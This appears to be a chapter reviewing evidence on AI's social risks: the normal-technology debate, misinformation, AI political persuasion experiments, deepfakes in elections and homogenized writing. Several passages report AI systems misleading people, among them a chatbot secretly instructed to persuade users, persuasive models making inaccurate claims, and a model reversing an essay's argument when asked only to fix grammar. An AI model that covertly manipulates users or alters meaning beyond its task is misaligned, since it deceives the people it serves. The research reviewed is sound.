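The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the optimistic position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

They distinguish what AI can do from what it changes. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people try the products, and organizations eventually rebuild their work around them. Most of the social effects come only with the last step. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the savings came from redesigning whole factories around production lines.

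Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

The delay gives institutions time to respond. The self-driving taxi company Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind. Professions can adapt too. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55 percent more radiologists than it did when Hinton said people should stop training them.

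Narayanan and Kapoor still expect serious social harms, including mass job losses in particular occupations, a declining free press, mass surveillance, concentrated power and support for authoritarian rule. They consider none of these catastrophic, but think they matter far more than accidents, attacks or rogue systems if AI is a normal technology. They see a resemblance to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but her scenario relies partly on cyberattackers, whereas they blame people and organizations pursuing their ordinary interests. They also doubt that the result would be existential.

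They don't specify how bad a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, and their precedents are less reassuring here than they are for taxis. They acknowledge that market pressure did not protect the public from social media and regulators were slow to act, because researchers still disagree about how much harm the recommendation algorithms did. Most of the harms on their list are closer to those of social media than to those of a car crash. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out much of what worries people about coups.

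Their main policy is resilience, which Kasirzadeh fears societies are losing. They want governments to protect the press and labour markets, build early-warning systems, shield whistleblowers, and tax AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few licensed developers, because this would concentrate power. But a reviewer on the legal site Jotwell points out that their argument still allows for laws on harms that already exist, such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

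### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed some of these claims. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. They explained that the two views rest on different arguments. Slow adoption delays AI's effects on jobs, but attackers can use AI without retraining staff or redesigning an office. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

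They also wrote, "we don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", and said that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences are at real risk. They called the policy response on resilience so far "underwhelming" and blamed a federal government that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate its agencies. This concession is important because their alternative to restricting AI depends on governments doing these things.

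Another qualification concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in a July conference address titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" some such break with the past occurs. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with forecasters who expect very rapid progress, had already limited the idea of a normal technology to the period before strong artificial general intelligence.

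The 2025 essay treated the speed of AI research as not directly relevant to AI's social effects. But in September 2026, Narayanan called fully closed-loop self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power. He expects people to keep control because they will still do the work that nobody can specify as a task, such as deciding what to attempt next, and this kind of self-improvement could remove them from the process. He still thinks obstacles outside the laboratory would prevent self-improvement from leading quickly to superintelligence.

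The condition is no longer remote. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. People still direct this research, but if AI comes to direct it, societies might have much less time to adapt. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) argues that sceptics shouldn't dismiss the possibility that superintelligence would compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

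### The demand for misinformation

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a narrower case for calm in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false stories were already plentiful before chatbots, and that the number of people who want to read them limits their effect. Most people in rich democracies see few such stories, and a small, committed minority consumes most of them.

Suppose 3,000 adults in a city seek out false political stories and each read five a day, for a total of 15,000 readings. If AI raises the supply from 200 new stories a day to 20,000, the total stays near 15,000, because those readers have more to choose from but no more time, and their neighbours have no new reason to join them.

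Simon and colleagues gave a similar answer to the fear that AI will make fakes more convincing. Propagandists could already edit photographs, and an old picture with a false caption often works just as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism rests partly on a prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They note that in many persuasion tests, researchers only ask participants whether they believe a claim, and participants have nothing to lose by believing it.

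The argument about demand works best for articles and posts that readers choose for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot about a vaccine or a new tax isn't looking for misinformation. A false or slanted answer reaches people outside the committed minority, and their lack of interest in false stories doesn't protect them. The argument also barely covers countries where the government controls most of the news.

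### Whose suffering the thresholds count

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that the language of existential risk is part of the problem. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) traces the race to build human-level AI to a family of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. One is longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. They argue that talk of saving humanity helps companies avoid responsibility for products that harm marginalized people and concentrate power. They prefer systems with a narrow, stated purpose, because engineers can test them.

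A calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk illustrates their worry. He took 10^16 as a low estimate of the future lives that extinction would prevent. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save an expected 10^8 lives, a hundred times as many as rescuing a million people today. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will find it hard to give priority to fixing a biased welfare system.

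Thresholds based on deaths can have a similar effect even if they don't count future people. A disaster that killed everyone in Kenya, about 55 million people, would reach only 7 percent of the death toll that the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament requires. A people of 5,000 could lose its land and language, and the loss would not come near any of the numerical thresholds.

But the history of an idea does not determine whether it is correct. Someone can reject both eugenics and longtermism and still fear a permanent dictatorship, because it would be terrible for people alive now.

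Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who work in the field themselves, argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that its central definitions depend on a "techno-utopian" vision of humanity's future that most people don't share. Bostrom's definition, for instance, requires a judgement about which future development is "desirable", and a small, unrepresentative group of scholars has made that judgement for everyone. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from such moral questions, to examine who is vulnerable as well as what threatens them, and to give the public a say. Their proposals might widen the meaning of "catastrophe", since a more representative group could decide that the end of elections in one country qualifies.

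*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint from the perspective of the global South. It criticizes wealthy parties for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots. It also finds the usual Western list of immediate harms inadequate, so shifting attention from future harms to those on that list would not satisfy this objection.

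The same dispute arose over the EU's Code of Practice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models shared by other developers, commented on the first draft in *EU AI Act* (2024). It objected that the list of systemic risks followed the priorities of a few large developers, and that people outside those companies would have to fight harder to be heard. In its view, the draft almost entirely missed the most likely source of large-scale harm, the careless use of immature systems in essential services. Its examples include AI-written code that causes a worldwide computer outage, and models that summarize people's histories for an agency assigning unemployment benefits.

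The four risks that the final Code requires every company to manage do not include this kind of failure. Hugging Face had a commercial interest in the outcome, because small developers find elaborate safety tests harder to afford. Its judgement in December 2024 that AI-assisted weapons were a remote concern also predates much more capable models. But the point about careless use doesn't depend on that judgement, because a benefits agency that wrongly cuts off 50,000 families does grave harm even without an attacker, a rogue model or any deaths.

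### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Many of these critics add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* disputes one well-known version of this claim, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments, conducted in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

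Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

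The existential headlines worked as intended, raising people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effects on their views of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 in the first | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
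| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 in the second, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 in the second, just short of significance after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

The correction allows for the number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some results will look significant by chance. The fall in perceived impact is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The one clearly significant change was that people in the first experiment who read about extinction became slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

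This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary people care less about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey participant can rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, while a legislator has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. Discrimination disappeared from the EU Code's main list during drafting while loss of control remained, as we would expect if the distraction claim were true. But there are other possible explanations, such as lobbying or the difficulty of testing a model for discrimination outside a particular use.

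Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners' messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Gilardi concludes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the debate about current and future risks "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

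### Why adaptation might fail this time

Past societies adapted because people had the skills and the power to make them adapt. When early factories maimed workers, the workers went on strike, reporters described the injuries, inspectors visited and voters elected reformers. Electricity didn't replace any of these people, but AI might do the work of all of them except the voters, who could still lose influence through gradual disempowerment.

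Narayanan and Kapoor reply that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. That would preserve a society's ability to adapt only if the supervisors could understand what they were approving and refuse it. A country could have full employment and still lose this ability if its supervisors merely signed off on AI's decisions, so job numbers alone can't settle the disagreement.

Adaptation can also come too late for the people who need it. The Industrial Revolution, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents, eventually brought higher wages and labour laws, but a handloom weaver who lost her livelihood in the 1820s gained nothing from protections her grandchildren enjoyed. Critics concerned with justice can fully accept the normal-technology account of the long run and still object that it leaves out the people harmed before society adapts.

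Those critics can accept that a present injustice could lead to a catastrophe. Using facial recognition to harass one minority is unjust from the first day, and the same cameras and databases could later help a government make its rule permanent. Strict limits on face searches would address both problems, which fits the argument of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that concerns about present and future harms usually support each other. Some policies, however, force a choice. Releasing powerful models openly would keep a few companies from controlling them, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

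## Can AI change what populations believe and how they vote?

AI could damage a country's politics by changing what people believe, or by leaving them unable to agree on what is true. Researchers have tested the first possibility on tens of thousands of people. They have much less evidence on the second, although it is closer to what many writers fear when they call AI's effect on information catastrophic.

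### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were then among the most advanced. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and the statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

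The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with the control group. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by 9.1. Reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by about 3 points more than that. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

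Today's models are much more capable, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that scale mattered less than how people trained and instructed a model. The persuasive effect of models trained with ten times more computing power was only 1.6 points larger. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. In the more successful method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 candidate replies would be, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. A group with limited computing power might therefore build a strong persuader and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models, although the researchers' scoring model was itself a version of GPT-4o.

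The instructions given to the models also mattered. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. This 2.3-point difference is the 27 percent gain that people often quote. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This offers some reassurance to people who fear propaganda designed for each reader. The paper also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the much larger British experiments did find one.

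The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but doing so made them less accurate. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model that the researchers told to invent information was no more persuasive. A propagandist might therefore gain little by lying deliberately, but the audience would still end up with many false beliefs.

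Opinions about presidential candidates moved much less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment, published by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later. When the team tried the same method in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, probably because few Americans had thought much about psychedelics, while most had already made up their minds about Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Lin and colleagues also swayed voters in Canada and Poland.

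AI persuasion appears to change what people do as well as how they answer surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is also more persuasive than skilled human campaigners, at least in written conversation.

### From one conversation to an electorate

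Campaigns struggle to find voters willing to discuss politics at length, but the researchers in these experiments supplied them. Outside a study, people can ignore the chatbot, close the window or hear the other side an hour later. However, some conditions of the experiments may have weakened the effect. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could have put them on guard, since people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

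People's opinions can also shift without changing their votes. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote against that candidate, while someone who moves from 45 to 55 may switch. An average shift of 10 points could therefore change very few votes in a polarized contest but many in a referendum on an unfamiliar subject.

AI's effect on an election depends partly on how many voters use it. Before the US midterms of November 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 21 percent of American adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. If all of them had a conversation with AI that moved them 10 points in the same direction, and 40 percent of the effect lasted until they voted, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.84 points (10 × 0.21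 × 0.40).

Exposure was lower in other surveys. In mid-October, 8 percent of U.S. adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about the elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The table also includes the smaller effect that Lin and colleagues found for presidential candidates.

| Illustration | Shift per person exposed | Voters exposed | Share of effect that lasts | Average shift in the electorate |
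|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy issue, AP-NORC exposure | 10 points | 21% | 40% | 0.84 points |
| Policy issue, Pew exposure | 10 points | 8% | 40% | 0.32 points |
| Presidential race, AP-NORC exposure | 2.5 points | 21% | One third | 0.18 points |
| Presidential race, Pew exposure | 2.5 points | 8% | One third | 0.07 points |

All four results are probably too high for ordinary use, because they assume that every exposed voter meets a determined persuader and that all the persuaders support the same side. If two thirds of the conversations favoured one side and one third favoured the other, the 0.84 points would fall to 0.28. However, if the conversations took place on the eve of the election, their effects would have no time to fade, and the first figure would rise to 2.1 points. Shifts of this size could decide a close race, such as Georgia in 2020, which Joe Biden won by about 0.2 percentage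 points, but they could not overturn a clear majority.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

A company that wanted to influence voters could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one side whenever a relevant subject came up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers built a working assistant with web search and a voice mode, and paid people to use it for four weeks so that they would get used to it.

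For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once in a relevant session, and only where the argument fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, similar to those in the earlier experiments.

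| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, treated as a vote | 1 percentage point, not significant | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had an effect equivalent to about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found with the best models of 2025. The hidden campaign was about a tenth as effective, partly because few conversations gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in that group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the assistant, but by the end 40 percent of the group still had not seen basic income mentioned.

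The rarity of the hidden arguments doesn't fully explain their smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that these arguments shifted the views of people who received them by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but changed their minds no more. A passing remark in a chat about household bills probably persuades less than a sustained debate. The typical hidden argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat.

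Participants also became slightly more likely to call the assistant biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers if it slanted its assistant more strongly. That is plausible, but participants used the slanted version about as much as the ordinary one during the eight weeks, so the company may lose fewer customers than their answers suggest.

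This experiment is the best available evidence that laboratory results overstate the danger from a chatbot in everyday use, but it does not rule out small effects that would matter in a close election. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 50 million users, changing the vote of one user in 500 would be a shift of 0.2 percentage points. The experiment's margin of error on votes ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, and a study would need more than 900,000 participants to reliably detect a 0.2-point shift. The researchers also tested only a change in instructions, whereas a company could train its model to persuade.

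Figures on ordinary use can also be misleading. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, in which about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. But someone who discusses the candidates in one of 200 conversations before an election also has a rate of 0.5 percent, and that one conversation may affect their vote. So low shares of conversations are compatible with the much higher shares of people in the surveys.

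### Deepfakes, Romania and the 2026 midterms

Some political scientists think that AI has already changed election results. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, traces recent "electoral shocks" to AI-driven interference. One of his examples is a fake recording of a liberal candidate discussing vote-rigging, which circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election. Altman says only that it "potentially" swayed the close result, and we cannot infer how many people changed their votes from the fact that voters heard it. He sees similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit referendum, years before modern chatbots existed.

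The United Nations scientific panel reports that researchers found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or planned to hold them in 2024. That is about two deepfakes per country in a year when countries with about half of the world's people had elections. The researchers will have missed some fakes, and one well-timed recording could do more damage than fifty crude ones. Still, a count of fakes can't show that they changed a result. The panel is inconsistent about their influence. In one passage it mentions "documented cases" of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but in its more detailed discussion it says that experts disagree about whether AI interfered in such cases.

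The most serious case is Romania, where the Constitutional Court in December 2024 annulled the first round of a presidential election, which the little-known candidate Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won. According to the United Nations panel, this was the first annulment of a presidential election over digital interference. Test accounts on a social media platform reportedly received content supporting one candidate several times more often than content supporting a rival. The platform disputed those findings, and the legal argument over the annulment continues.

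Even if the court was right about the interference, the case is weak evidence about AI persuasion. The dispute concerns which posts a recommendation system showed to users, and whether someone organized accounts to promote them. People could have written all of the posts. Recommendation systems use machine learning, so it is reasonable to call this an AI harm, but we cannot estimate its size from experiments with chatbots.

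AI was much more visible in the 2026 US midterms than in the 2024 election cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in 2024, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project said its figure was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. These figures measure campaign spending rather than its effect on voters. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, and producing an advertisement with AI does not obviously make it more convincing.

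NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters asked chatbots to research their ballots and even to help choose candidates. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes tests of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

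A wrong deadline from a chatbot can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions. Such errors would change the election result only if they affected one side's supporters more than the other's. That could happen if one party's voters relied on chatbots more, or if the errors were concentrated in states that had recently changed their voting rules.

### Losing a shared reality

Persuasion moves people towards a particular belief, so researchers can measure how far they have moved. A society can also lose the ability to settle what is true without moving in any direction. The United Nations panel distinguishes three ways in which AI could contribute:

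- Epistemic erosion is the gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood.
- The liar's dividend is the advantage that a dishonest person gains because fakes exist, which makes it easier to deny real evidence.
- Synthetic consensus is a false impression of wide public agreement, which someone creates by producing AI content on a large scale.

A deepfake that fools nobody could still contribute to epistemic erosion if it made people doubt genuine recordings. The argument that only a small minority wants to read false stories is less reassuring here, because the harm comes from disbelieving true ones. Some extra doubt is healthy when fakes are common, but it becomes a problem if people reject real recordings as readily as fake ones, or accept whichever recordings suit their side.

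*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. These false claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

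The result for video may not last. The paper appeared before convincing AI video was widely available, when viewers had better reason to assume that a clip was real. Checking whether a clip is real is still not easy. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that studies elections, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A voter who asks a chatbot whether a scandalous clip is real may therefore get a useless answer. Repeating the experiments would show whether politicians have become able to dismiss video as easily as text.

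There is less evidence for synthetic consensus. Altman imagines a 2029 referendum in which AI-generated mothers, soldiers and factory workers argue in thousands of online forums until voters think nearly everyone supports mass deportation, and the measure wins 58 percent of the vote. Real operations have been much smaller. Ahmed describes one that OpenAI stopped and then reported in October 2026. Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories, so the operation deceived editors, but this does not show that it changed readers' views of what other people thought.

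### What catastrophic scale would require

Changing the result of one election is not a catastrophe under most of the definitions compared earlier, so a catastrophe would require much larger effects than those needed to win a close race. If everyone in a country had one conversation with the most persuasive system that Hackenburg and colleagues could design, and 40 percent of its 15.9-point effect lasted, the average shift would be 6.4 points. That would be huge by the standards of political campaigns, but many elections would still have the same result. A larger shift would need repeated conversations whose effects accumulated. Velez and colleagues found no sign that effects accumulated over eight weeks, although they tested only brief, hidden arguments.

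The conversations would also have to push in the same direction. In a country with several competing chatbots, independent newspapers and an active opposition, much of the effect would probably cancel out, and outsiders could test the chatbots for bias. But a shared slant could arise by accident. The United Nations panel cites a study across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably, possibly because state media had shaped the text the models learned from. Competition between chatbots gives less protection if they all learned from the same material.

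Smaller shifts could be catastrophic if they led people to ignore advice that keeps them alive. If a pandemic vaccine lowered each person's chance of dying by half a percentage point, AI would have to persuade 200 million people, about 2.5 percent of the world's population, to refuse it to cause 1 million extra deaths. That is the lower limit of the top grade that Saeri and colleagues used. Ordinary chatbots would have to argue against the vaccine to have this effect, but the evidence suggests that they usually challenge false claims. In the Brennan Center's tests, they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues also cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A hostile group could train a model to do the opposite, but it would then have to attract hundreds of millions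 of users.

A government that already controls information could meet these conditions more easily than a campaign in a free election. It could require everyone to use an approved chatbot, train it to persuade, ban outside tests and censor opposing messages that would weaken its effect. Users who noticed the bias could not switch to another chatbot. In a country with a sixth of the world's people, even a modest effect on each person could help to keep a regime in power. The main experiments are weak evidence of how large that effect would be, because they took place in democracies, where participants could hear the other side as soon as the conversation ended.

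## Does AI narrow culture and weaken independent judgement?

A cultural catastrophe could take two forms. A society could permanently lose most of its variety in languages, ideas and values. Or the variety could survive in a culture that no longer responds to the people living in it, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes the first form as a kind of lock-in, in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or vanish. Evidence of this first form would have to show that AI is reducing variety and that the loss is permanent.

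### Is writing becoming more alike?

To compare thousands of texts, researchers often convert each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate how similar the lists are on average. If the average rises over time, people seem to be writing more alike. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that this conclusion can be wrong, because some versions of the measure mostly track text length.

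Liu and Shu re-examined an earlier study by Liu of 6 million comments on two political Reddit forums. Liu had reported that after late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, conservatives' comments became more alike than expected from the earlier trend, while liberals' comments changed far less. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to different lengths and found that the 150-word versions looked more alike than the 10-word versions of the same comments, by eight times the size of the reported change. They also replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month, and still found 81 percent of the reported gap between conservatives and liberals. The gap disappeared once they corrected for length.

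Data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gave a similar result. Answers on two technical sites grew longer after ChatGPT appeared, which made them look increasingly similar on the uncorrected measure. After the correction, 575,000 answers from eight sites showed no sign that the technical sites had become more uniform. Liu and Shu found 12 studies that compared different periods and judged half of them to be at risk of the same error.

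The results don't rule out convergence. Even after the correction, all four groups of Reddit users were more alike after 2022 than their 2021–22 trends predicted. Groups on the same forum tended to move together, so the cause may have been something about each forum.

The evidence from scientific papers is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) analysed 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. Vocabulary grew more varied in recent years. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but the level was back to normal by 2026. Words typical of chatbots became common around 2024 and then became less common.

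*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) covers 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before and two years after ChatGPT's release, and compares 3,000 human passages with AI-improved versions. The AI versions had a narrower vocabulary, and trends in the published papers were broadly consistent with the changes AI made. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the CHI result, because a field's vocabulary can grow as authors take up new subjects, even if AI narrows the wording of individual passages.

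Some of the lost variety comes from writers' personal backgrounds. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of writers' native languages have weakened in research abstracts. The traces weakened much more when an AI model rewrote every abstract, but that result is an upper limit because researchers use AI more selectively. A researcher writing in a second language may be glad to lose those traces.

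AI editing can change an argument as well as its wording. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models the first drafts of 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, along with the comments human experts had written on them. The students' own revisions had been small and varied, but the models made larger changes that all moved the essays in a similar direction. When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed one student's claim that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, writing instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. The three models were small, fast versions, and stronger ones may follow such instructions better.

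In a second experiment, researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use AI. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side. However, participants chose how much to use the AI, and those without strong opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

### Better for each writer, narrower for the group

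Suppose 100 students write short stories and come up with 60 different plots. If they all use the same AI model for help, every story is better, but there are only 30 different plots. Each student has a good reason to use the model, even though together they produce less variety.

A well-known 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from AI improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Liu and Shu reanalysed the 293 stories and also found an increase in similarity. Among writers who saw one AI idea, the increase was 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations, depending on the embedding used to measure similarity, compared with 0.56 in the original study. AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer, and correcting for length under one embedding reduced the effect to 0.21, just short of statistical significance.

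The same trade-off may affect which questions scientists study. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists using AI had three to five times the output and citations, while science as a whole covered a smaller range of topics. That could do more damage than scientists favoring certain words, because they might miss an important discovery in a neglected topic. AI is also affecting peer review. An analysis of a leading AI conference in 2026 found that AI had written or heavily edited 21 percent of the reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance.

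*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews studies of variety, most of which compared purely human text with purely machine-made text. One of these, an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, found that each extra human essay added more new ideas than each extra essay by GPT-4. Such comparisons leave out people who write with AI, and the loss of variety may be smaller when they reject or rework what it suggests.

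A model can also vary its wording and still make its users' writing more alike. *SlopBench* (2026) measured surface style and found that the output of every model it tested was more diverse than a set of human texts. But it cites Sourati and colleagues' study of 880,000 texts, in which writing assistants reduced differences in complexity and made individual authors harder to recognize.

Personalized AI might preserve more variety. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to identify conditions under which an assistant that adapts to each author can keep authors' styles distinct. But Qiu and colleagues argue that, for beliefs, personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

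### Languages and state media

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimize AI models for only a small fraction of them, according to the United Nations scientific panel. The panel estimates that over 1,000 other languages already have the social, digital and data foundations to be included. The gap in model quality between dominant and underrepresented languages does not appear to be narrowing.

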